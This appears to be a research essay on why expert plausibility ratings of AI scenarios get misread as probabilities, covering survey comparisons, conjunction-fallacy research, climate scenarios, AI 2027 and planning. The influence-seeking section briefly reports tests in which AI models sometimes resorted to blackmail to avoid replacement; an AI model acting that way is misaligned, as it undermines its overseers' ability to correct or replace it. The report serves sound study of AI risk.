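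More recent answers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If so, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Spreading the probability evenly between these dates and multiplying by 0.8 gives a rough comparison with the 2022 bands:

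| Arrival | 2022 likelihood rating (HLMI) | 2026 estimate from FRI medians (AGI) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2042 | 0.42 | 24% |
| 2042 to 2061 | 0.66 | 31% |
| 2062 to 2099 | 0.43 | 25% |
| Not before 2100 | Not offered | 20% |

The order is the same, including the near tie between the early and late bands. But this holds only if the last row is kept separate from "over 40 years", which has no end date. Combining the two gives 45 percent, which would put late or no arrival first.

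FRI's definition of AGI is also much stricter than the survey's definition of HLMI. An AGI system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The same experts would presumably have given earlier dates for AI that can do most cognitive tasks.

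Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power give central estimates in the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND. If these estimates are right, the early band, which the 2022 respondents ranked last, is the most likely.

Some evidence suggests that experts update their forecasts too slowly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a system can complete at a given success rate. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its 2026 survey, the longest at an 80 percent success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This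 is only one benchmark, and long software tasks are a small part of what people do at work. But the result showed, less than three weeks after the survey opened, that the year-end forecast was probably too low, and none of the 2022 ratings can be tested that quickly.

Whether anyone can judge the early band depends on the definition of HLMI. *Instructions*, another version of the 2022 questionnaire, describes a spectrum that starts with systems capable of independent decision-making in more than two domains. AI agents in 2026 arguably meet this definition, which would mean HLMI arrived in under 20 years. AI Impacts defines HLMI as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and no system is close to that. *Instructions* also told respondents to assume that AI can become radically transformative this century, which may explain why the list has no condition for HLMI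 never arriving.

### The speed of takeoff

Fast takeoff scored 0.45 in 2022, and Kilian and colleagues concluded that belief in it had declined. If that score were a probability, belief would instead have at least doubled since Müller and Bostrom's survey. Their respondents gave a median probability of 10 percent, and a mean of 19 percent, that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI. A takeoff lasting days would also meet this description, so it can't be more probable than a takeoff within two years.

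The two formats probably produce different numbers. Respondents in 2012 and 2013 chose a percentage from a menu that started at zero, while those in 2022 ticked one of five labels. The comparison is therefore not evidence of a rise or a decline.

The LEAP survey's 23 percent for rapid progress isn't comparable with the Kilian survey's rating of a fast takeoff either, because "rapid" describes how capable AI is in 2030 and "fast" describes how long a jump takes. Steady improvement could produce the rapid scenario without any takeoff, and a takeoff could happen in 2050 after slow progress until 2030.

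A question from METR (2025) bears more directly on fast takeoff. In a pilot with FRI, eight experts and ten superforecasters considered whether AI progress would triple in speed. A takeoff within days would involve far more than a tripling, so it can be no more likely by a given date than a tripling is. Eighteen people are too few to settle how likely a tripling is, but a larger panel could answer the same question.

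Events can't yet confirm or refute the condition, because it concerns what happens after a system reaches roughly human level. Once people agree that such a system exists, they should be able to tell fairly easily whether the change that follows takes days or years. Until then, they can watch for the causes of that change. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider long timelines if AI systems automate more than half of AI research, and Nordmann's approach leads to the same measure.

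In METR's 2026 result, one new model doubled the previous longest task length. This is a large step, but it doesn't show a system improving itself within days, and it fits the moderate conditions at least as well as it fits such rapid self-improvement.

### One developer or many

Respondents rated multipolar diffusion (0.66) well above centralised diffusion (0.38), and events so far have matched this. Sarma and colleagues used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write most of the first draft of their report, which suggests that no single laboratory was far ahead of the others.

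But the multipolar condition requires technological parity between leading companies in several countries, and those three companies are all American. The Chinese company DeepSeek strengthened the case that this parity extends beyond one country when it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It also made the model free to download, which counts toward the decentralised condition (0.49). The present looks like a mixture of the multipolar and decentralised conditions.

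The conditions also describe who has the technology when somebody develops HLMI, so today's competition doesn't show whether they will hold. One company could still pull ahead, especially if AI speeds up its research. The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual, and power centralisation an 18.0 percent chance. These estimates are compatible with multipolar diffusion, since a few companies can compete with each other and still hold most of the power.

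A good test would specify the measure in advance. For example, researchers could ask whether, on a fixed date, the best models from at least three companies in at least two countries will score within ten points of each other on a given benchmark. This question leaves out much of what "multipolar" means, but people with opposite expectations could agree on the result.

### Influence-seeking

Influence-seeking was rated 0.65 for likelihood and 0.84 for impact. The 0.65 is not a 65 percent chance that AI systems will seek power, because *Instructions* and the definitions sheet both treat influence-seeking as a contender for the most dangerous unsolved problem. A respondent who thought that every advanced system would seek some power, but that goal misalignment would be the bigger problem, could have rated influence-seeking low. Goal misalignment did score higher for likelihood, at 0.74.

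Grace and colleagues asked a more direct question in their 2023 survey. Of the traits they listed for AI systems in 2043, "take actions to attain power" was the only one whose median answer was below an even chance. This may partly contradict the 2022 rating, but their respondents had published machine-learning papers, while Kilian recruited partly on forums about AI risk. Their respondents also rated whether AI systems would try to gain power, not whether this would be the worst remaining problem.

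Kilian and colleagues cited a 2019 OpenAI experiment in which agents playing hide-and-seek learned, without instructions, to hoard objects from the other team. Newer experiments are closer to what people worry about. In June 2025, Anthropic reported tests that placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. The researchers designed situations in which harmful behaviour was the only way for the models to avoid replacement or achieve their goals, and models from every developer sometimes resorted to it, including blackmail. The tests show that current systems can behave this way under pressure, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

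For impact, the closest comparison is AI misalignment in the study by Saeri and colleagues, although that category covers more than power-seeking. The experts gave misalignment about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual and 9 percent with pragmatic mitigations. It wasn't among the five risks with the highest average severity, but false information was, even though its chance of catastrophe was lower (12.8 percent). The experts apparently put more probability on both ends of the severity scale for misalignment. A single impact average such as 0.84 would hide that pattern.

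The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters consider a major harmful event caused by AI more likely than not by 2050. A forecast of an event with a minimum number of deaths can be checked, unlike a judgment about the "most dangerous concern". But misuse or an ordinary failure could also cause such an event, so people would need to investigate the cause before concluding anything about influence-seeking.

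### Changed expectations, changed questions

Differences between surveys from different years can reflect what people expect, how researchers asked and who answered. Müller and Bostrom found a median date of 2040 for a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), while the combined forecast in the 2022 survey from AI Impacts was about 2059. The surveys' different definitions of HLMI explain the later date better than a sharp rise in pessimism during a decade of rapid progress. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that do most professions as well as a typical human, while AI Impacts asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

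This effect is clearest within a single survey. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found a median of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task (HLMI) and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Sarma and colleagues point out this 69-year gap and add that different framings of the same definition can shift the date by 10 to 15 years. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. That shift is about as large as a framing effect, so it is meaningful only because AI Impacts kept its wording nearly the same.

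Results can also depend heavily on who answers. Müller and Bostrom put the same question to four groups. Participants at AGI conferences put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 24 percent on average, compared with 8 percent among the most cited AI authors and 6 percent among members of a Greek AI association. A survey that drew mostly on conference participants one year and highly cited authors the next would show a large fall in concern even if nobody had changed their mind.

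Asking the same people the same question twice gives the clearest evidence of changed expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with a ten-level scale for the importance of technologies, on which level 8 is comparable to electricity. Over nine months, the average level that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. But about three quarters of the 264 people who answered both times stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

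Superforecasters are a useful check on experts, who may overrate the importance of their own field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that the two groups usually make similar forecasts, but that experts tend to predict more progress when the forecasts differ. Kilian and colleagues had no comparison group, and they cannot survey the same people again because their survey was anonymous. They could still put the same questions, with the wording unchanged, to a new sample from the same sources, which would be far more informative than comparing their ratings with other researchers' percentages.

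### Testing order, coverage and calibration

Later events can test the ratings in three ways, which need very different amounts of evidence.

*Order* refers to whether the conditions that experts rated highest come true more often than their alternatives. If one condition in each of the 14 dimensions proves correct, someone choosing at random would pick the right one in 4.3 dimensions on average (10 × 1/3 + 4 × 1/4), and would get eight or more right only about 4 percent of the time. The order would therefore look better than luck if the experts' top choices were right in eight or more dimensions. However, the dimensions aren't independent, so one wrong idea about AI could make the experts' choices wrong in several at once.

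*Coverage* is whether the list includes what happens. This test can begin much earlier, because a single development that fits no condition reveals a gap. It also shows when a condition is out of date. In the 2022 survey, "low" capability meant that AI would remain about as capable as it was then, and progress has already ruled this out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes four classes of OECD scenarios for 2030. Even in the one where progress stalls, AI can quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours. The OECD calls all four plausible and doesn't rank them, so coverage is the main thing anyone will be able to check about them.

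Ratings are *calibrated* if, for example, about 66 percent of the conditions rated 0.66 come true. Distinguishing a true rate of 66 percent from one of 45 percent would take roughly 20 independent conditions rated 0.66, but the whole survey has only 46 conditions, and most of them are closely related.

The ratings within a dimension add up to far more than 1, so they are too high if they are read as probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes, regardless of what happens with AI.

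## How a ranking comes to be read as a prediction, and what prevents it

In 2022, Kilian told potential respondents that his project was not meant for prediction or forecasting. But in the published study, Kilian and colleagues report many of the ratings as percentages and some as probabilities. For example, respondents chose verbal answers about HLMI arriving in 20 to 40 years, and the researchers averaged these to 0.66. They report this result as 66 percent in the text and as "almost 70 percent probability" in a caption.

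| Wording in the study | What the ratings support |
|---|---|
| HLMI in 20 to 40 years, at "almost 70 percent probability" | This band had the highest average of the three, 0.66 |
| The "probability of influence-seeking" was higher than expected | Its average rating was 0.65, and the researchers had expected less |
| Participants ranked Shadow Intelligent Networks "between somewhat and very likely" | Participants rated several of its conditions highly, but nobody rated the scenario |
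| Accelerating Change is "one of the more plausible" futures | The researchers think so, and several of its conditions had high averages |

The claim about Shadow Intelligent Networks goes furthest beyond the data. A scenario can't be more likely than its least likely condition, so high ratings for the parts don't make the whole likely. The researchers also present their timeline results alongside forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and quote an AI researcher who put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50 percent. Readers who see 66 percent beside these figures will naturally read it as a probability too.

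Kilian and colleagues clearly warn against this reading in the same study. They write that technological systems are too complex for viable prediction because people lack the knowledge and data. They call some of their scenarios highly speculative and accept that warnings of a coming AI winter could be right. They also note that the ratings behind Shadow Intelligent Networks varied a lot between conditions. Their use of "percent" is partly excusable because the likelihood scale they borrowed from MITRE has percentage ranges.

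But because the warnings are about the study as a whole and the percentages are attached to particular results, someone who copies the caption into a briefing will probably omit the warnings.

### Why a detailed future seems likely

Adding a detail to a description cannot make it more probable. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) calls this the conjunction rule and shows how often people break it.

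Their best-known example is Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 88 students how closely she resembles the typical member of various groups, and 85 percent ranked feminists above feminist bank tellers, and feminist bank tellers above bank tellers. That order is reasonable for resemblance, but when other people ranked the same statements by probability, most of them also put "bank teller and active feminist" above "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The error rate was 89 percent among undergraduates without statistical training and 85 percent among doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory.

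People make a similar mistake when examples of a narrow category come to mind more easily than examples of the broader category that contains it. Tversky and Kahneman asked how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" appear in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. They asked another group about seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, which include all the "ing" words, and the median was 4.7.

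Professional forecasters did no better. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension in the same year. The geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very high answers, was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events. Adding the invasion made the scenario less probable, but it also gave a reason for the suspension.

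No forecaster saw both versions, so none could notice the contradiction. Someone who reads a single detailed AI scenario is in the same position.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that the rules of probability apply only to repeatable events, so people who break them when judging a unique event haven't made an error. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) describes a test of this with repeatable events, using everyday weather such as rain and wind. The 83 participants each judged 12 combinations, and they broke the conjunction rule in 49 percent of their answers. The uniqueness of an event therefore can't fully explain why people break the rules.

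The wording of a question affects how often people judge two conditions together to be more likely than one of them alone. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of respondents made this error. When they asked how many of 100 men fit each description, only 25 percent did. Counting people probably makes it easier to see that one group is inside the other.

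Respondents to the AI survey mostly avoided this problem because they rated one condition at a time. But some conditions, such as "fast" and "misuse", already describe several linked events. Each extra detail makes a condition narrower, and the experiments suggest that it may also make the condition more convincing. The finished scenarios contain far more linked details, so the risk is greater for their readers.

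### The effect of imagining an event

Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, studied 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election. A Jimmy Carter victory seemed more likely to those who had imagined it than to those who had imagined Gerald Ford winning.

Earlier researchers had found that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem more likely, and they thought this was because people invent causes for it. Carroll's simpler account was that an event seems more likely once it is easier to imagine. Later experiments found that imagining the same event repeatedly can strengthen the effect.

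Derek Koehler reviewed this research in 1991 and concluded that people become more confident in a hypothesis after they temporarily treat it as true. While treating it as true, they interpret the evidence on that assumption and look for more evidence that fits. But imagining an outcome doesn't always make it seem more likely. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a disease. Students whose version had vague, hard-to-picture symptoms rated their chance of catching it lower than students who hadn't imagined it rated theirs.

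These findings suggest that AI futures with a familiar plot will get higher ratings than equally probable ones that are hard to picture. Kilian and colleagues come close to treating ease of imagination as evidence. They call Accelerating Change one of the more plausible futures and soon afterward note that several of its conditions are "relatively easy to extrapolate". That ease could support the rating if the extrapolation follows a measured trend, but it could also mean that the story resembles others people have read.

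The order of the questions may also matter, because respondents who rate impact first have just imagined the event whose likelihood they rate next. Researchers can test for this by randomising the order.

Thinking about alternatives reduces the effect. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that people who explained a second plausible outcome became less attached to the first. This is a good reason to give readers several scenarios at once. Most of these experiments involved students and familiar subjects such as elections and sport, so the effect may not be as large among AI experts.

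### The precedent of climate scenarios

Climate researchers have argued for more than twenty years about assigning probabilities to scenarios. In 2000, the IPCC published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and deliberately gave none of them a probability. In 2001, it projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100, again without saying which part of the range was more likely.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers would have to guess the probabilities themselves and that specialists would guess better. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, so researchers can't estimate their probability as they would for a physical quantity. Other scientists assigned probabilities anyway. That same year, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated all the scenarios as equally likely and calculated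 a 90 percent range of 1.7 to 4.9°C of warming.

A new set of four pathways followed in 2011. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it would cause by 2100. Its designers placed it at about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy, but many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual". One likely reason is that studies often compared it with the lowest pathway, which made the two look like a choice between doing nothing and acting.

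Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this label in *Nature* in 2020. They pointed out that RCP8.5 would require about five times as much coal use by the end of the century. They thought existing policies were leading to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5, and worried that presenting the worst case as the expected one would make the problem seem hopeless.

Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 later that year. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within about 1 percent of the pathway. That supports using RCP8.5 for the next few decades, but it is much weaker evidence for using it for 2100, because the pathways differ most in the second half of the century.

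In 2019, Emily Ho and colleagues had already used experts' judgments to calculate probabilities for different ranges of emissions. The experts compared the ranges two at a time and judged how much more likely one was than the other. They disagreed widely but clearly didn't think all the ranges were equally likely. They gave emissions as high as RCP8.5 roughly a 5 percent chance even without new climate policy. So specialists could give useful rough probabilities, although the original scenarios had none.

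The IPCC's 2021 report still assigned no probabilities to its scenarios, but it noted that researchers considered the highest ones unlikely. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the next generation of climate models, have since dropped the previous highest emissions level as implausible. Their seven pathways have names such as "high", "medium" and "very low", which describe emissions without suggesting that any pathway is the default.

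The comparison with AI is imperfect. Every climate pathway gives emissions in tonnes for each year, so researchers can see when the world leaves it. Nobody can similarly measure how far the present is from Shadow Intelligent Networks. Climate researchers can also separate what people choose to emit from how the atmosphere responds, while a fast takeoff depends on human decisions and unknown technical facts together.

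Climate researchers and journalists mistook an extreme scenario for the expected one. Readers of the AI study are more likely to make that mistake with the middle scenario and ignore Emergence, which the study assesses as the least likely.

### How people read *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills humanity. The story reached people far outside the field, including the US vice president, JD Vance, who said he had read it.

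Unlike Kilian and colleagues, Kokotajlo and his co-authors wanted to describe what they thought would happen, and they called their scenario, "AI 2027", their best guess. But many readers took the title to mean that AGI would probably arrive in 2027. The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely and that their median dates were somewhat later.

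The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for the arrival of AGI:

| 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 13% | 11% | 9% | 47% |

The forecaster's most likely year for AGI is 2027, but the forecaster thinks there is an 85 percent chance that it will not arrive that year. The median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50 percent. Although this forecaster could reasonably set a story in 2027, "AGI in 2027" would be a poor summary of the forecast. Similarly, the highest-rated condition in a survey can still be unlikely.

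Sarma and colleagues describe *AI 2027* as a scenario exercise and report that Kokotajlo's own estimate moved from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. Part of that apparent change may come from comparing a most likely year with a median. Sarma and colleagues consider such revisions healthy and think the difference between 2027 and 2030 matters little in practice. That seems right for deciding whether governments should prepare at all, but three years matter a great deal to a government that needs two years to pass a law and another to hire inspectors.

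### What a ranking is good for

Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around. They compare this with defence planning, where planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or a large terrorist attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. Planners look for scenarios that are plausible, have serious consequences and would be hard to handle, especially without preparation. The same approach works for AI scenarios, and several uses of the Kilian study need no probabilities.

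A planner can test a proposal against every scenario. Suppose a government wants to inspect the companies with the largest data centres once a year:

| Scenario | What happens to the plan |
|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Small groups find the new approach, so the inspectors visit the wrong places |
| Accelerating Change | Inspections work as long as companies more powerful than the government allow them |
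| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Each system passes, but nobody checks what the systems do together |
| Emergence | The takeoff lasts days and happens between two visits, possibly in another country |

The plan has a different weakness in each scenario, and some are easy to fix. For example, the government could require companies to report incidents involving several systems.

A second use is choosing warning signs. A useful sign is much more common in one scenario than in the others. Rising test scores would be a poor choice because they would appear in most of the scenarios. Governments taking over AI companies would be a better choice because it fits Emergence and contradicts Accelerating Change, in which power passes from governments to companies.

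A sign's value depends on how much more common it is in one scenario than in the others. If a planner gives Emergence a 5 percent chance, the odds are 1 to 19. Seeing a sign that is six times as common in Emergence as in the other scenarios raises the odds to 6 to 19, a 24 percent chance. The chance stays at 5 percent if the sign is equally common in all of them.

During recruitment, Kilian planned three tentative indicators for each of 43 conditions. The published study doesn't include them, though they might have been more useful to governments than the averages.

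Sarma and colleagues warn against letting such signs automatically trigger a response. AI systems have passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People also disagree about what a milestone means once a system has reached it. A government can avoid most of these problems by committing in advance to a review when a sign appears, while leaving the response open.

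Planners can also use rankings to find neglected combinations. They can list pairs of conditions rated high for impact and moderate for likelihood, remove the contradictory pairs, and check which of the rest have no plan. One candidate is an uncontrolled transition within ten years that leaves a single laboratory or government programme as the only holder of the technology. Planners may have thought less about this because it is less dramatic than a takeoff within days, but each of its two conditions has an average impact rating of at least 0.60.

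### When the lowest-ranked scenario matters most

Suppose a government can afford either a team of inspectors or an emergency team that can shut down a dangerous system within hours. The table gives invented figures, in billions, for the damage each would prevent.

| | Balancing Act | Accelerating Change | Shadow Intelligent Networks | Emergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
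| Emergency team | 0 | 1 | 2 | 50 |

The inspectors do at least as well in the three higher-ranked scenarios. If the government gives Emergence a probability *p* and divides the rest equally, the inspectors' average advantage in the other three is 1 billion. The emergency team is the better choice when

50*p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above 1/51, or about 2 percent. If the government instead puts all the remaining probability on Accelerating Change, where the inspectors have their largest advantage, the threshold rises to 2/52, or about 4 percent.

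If exactly one of the four scenarios will happen, the least likely can have any probability from 0 to 25 percent, so Emergence's last place doesn't settle the choice. A planner who drops it because of its rank will choose the inspectors, even if its probability is 15 percent. If the planner instead treats the average rating of 0.417 for its speed, diffusion and timeline as a probability, they will choose the emergency team, even if the true figure is 1 percent. It would be more useful to ask experts whether the probability is above 4 percent, below 2 percent or somewhere in between.

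The answer also depends on how likely the emergency team is to succeed. If it has only a one in ten chance of stopping a takeoff that lasts hours, it prevents 5 billion of damage on average instead of 50. The threshold is then 1/6, about 17 percent, and the case for the inspectors is much stronger. Sarma and colleagues similarly say that forecasts often don't help decision-makers because they don't show how a decision would change the outcome. They recommend asking conditional questions, such as how the forecast would change under a different policy.

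### The cost of ignoring probability

Sarma and colleagues present the objection that preparing for every plausible scenario can waste a lot of money. Resources spent on speculative dangers are not available for present ones. Early regulation can favour large companies over start-ups, discourage open-source development and hinder AI tools for defence. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. If planners may always point to a possible catastrophe, they can justify almost any amount of spending.

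If someone replaces the 50 billion in the example above with 50,000 billion, the emergency team comes out ahead at a probability of about 1 in 50,000, which no expert can tell from zero. A planner should therefore be suspicious of any decision that depends entirely on one enormous loss and a tiny, unmeasured chance.

Sarma and colleagues respond by separating measures that help in many scenarios from those that make sense only on a particular timeline. The first group includes technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and ways of tracking trends. Governments can start on these without settling when AGI will arrive. The second group includes strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense only if powerful AI is close.

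This only partly answers the objection. Even useful measures compete for the same budget, and a government has to decide how much testing capacity is enough. The climate dispute suggests that planners will use weights whether or not researchers provide them. Rough probabilities for a few scenarios, with wide ranges, are better than equal weights assumed by default.

### Rules for reporting the ratings

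The evidence supports some fairly simple rules for researchers who publish plausibility ratings:

- Write "an average of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1", and keep "percent" and "probability" for questions that asked for them. Print the total for each dimension beside the ratings, so that readers can see they aren't shares of 100 percent.
- Put the warning in the caption or table, because people copy these without the surrounding text.
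- Say who judged what. If respondents rated only the conditions, the researchers should present any ranking of whole scenarios as their own.
- Beside each scenario, give the rating of its least likely condition, and explain that the whole story can't be more likely than that condition. Readers of a long, convincing story need this most.
- Publish the scenarios together, at similar length and with a similar amount of detail. If one has a vivid plot and the others are outlines, readers will probably find the vivid one more likely.
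- Choose names that describe the content. "Fast and centralised" is duller than "Emergence" but tells readers more. Avoid "business as usual", and avoid a year unless the date is a forecast.
- If users need probabilities, ask for them in a separate question with a deadline and a "none of these" option. Comparisons of two scenarios at a time, as in the study by Ho and colleagues, may be easier for experts than percentages. For combinations, ask in how many of 100 imagined futures the first condition holds, and in how many of those the second holds too.
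- Set a date for reviewing the list, and withdraw anything that events have ruled out, such as the "low" capability condition of 2022.
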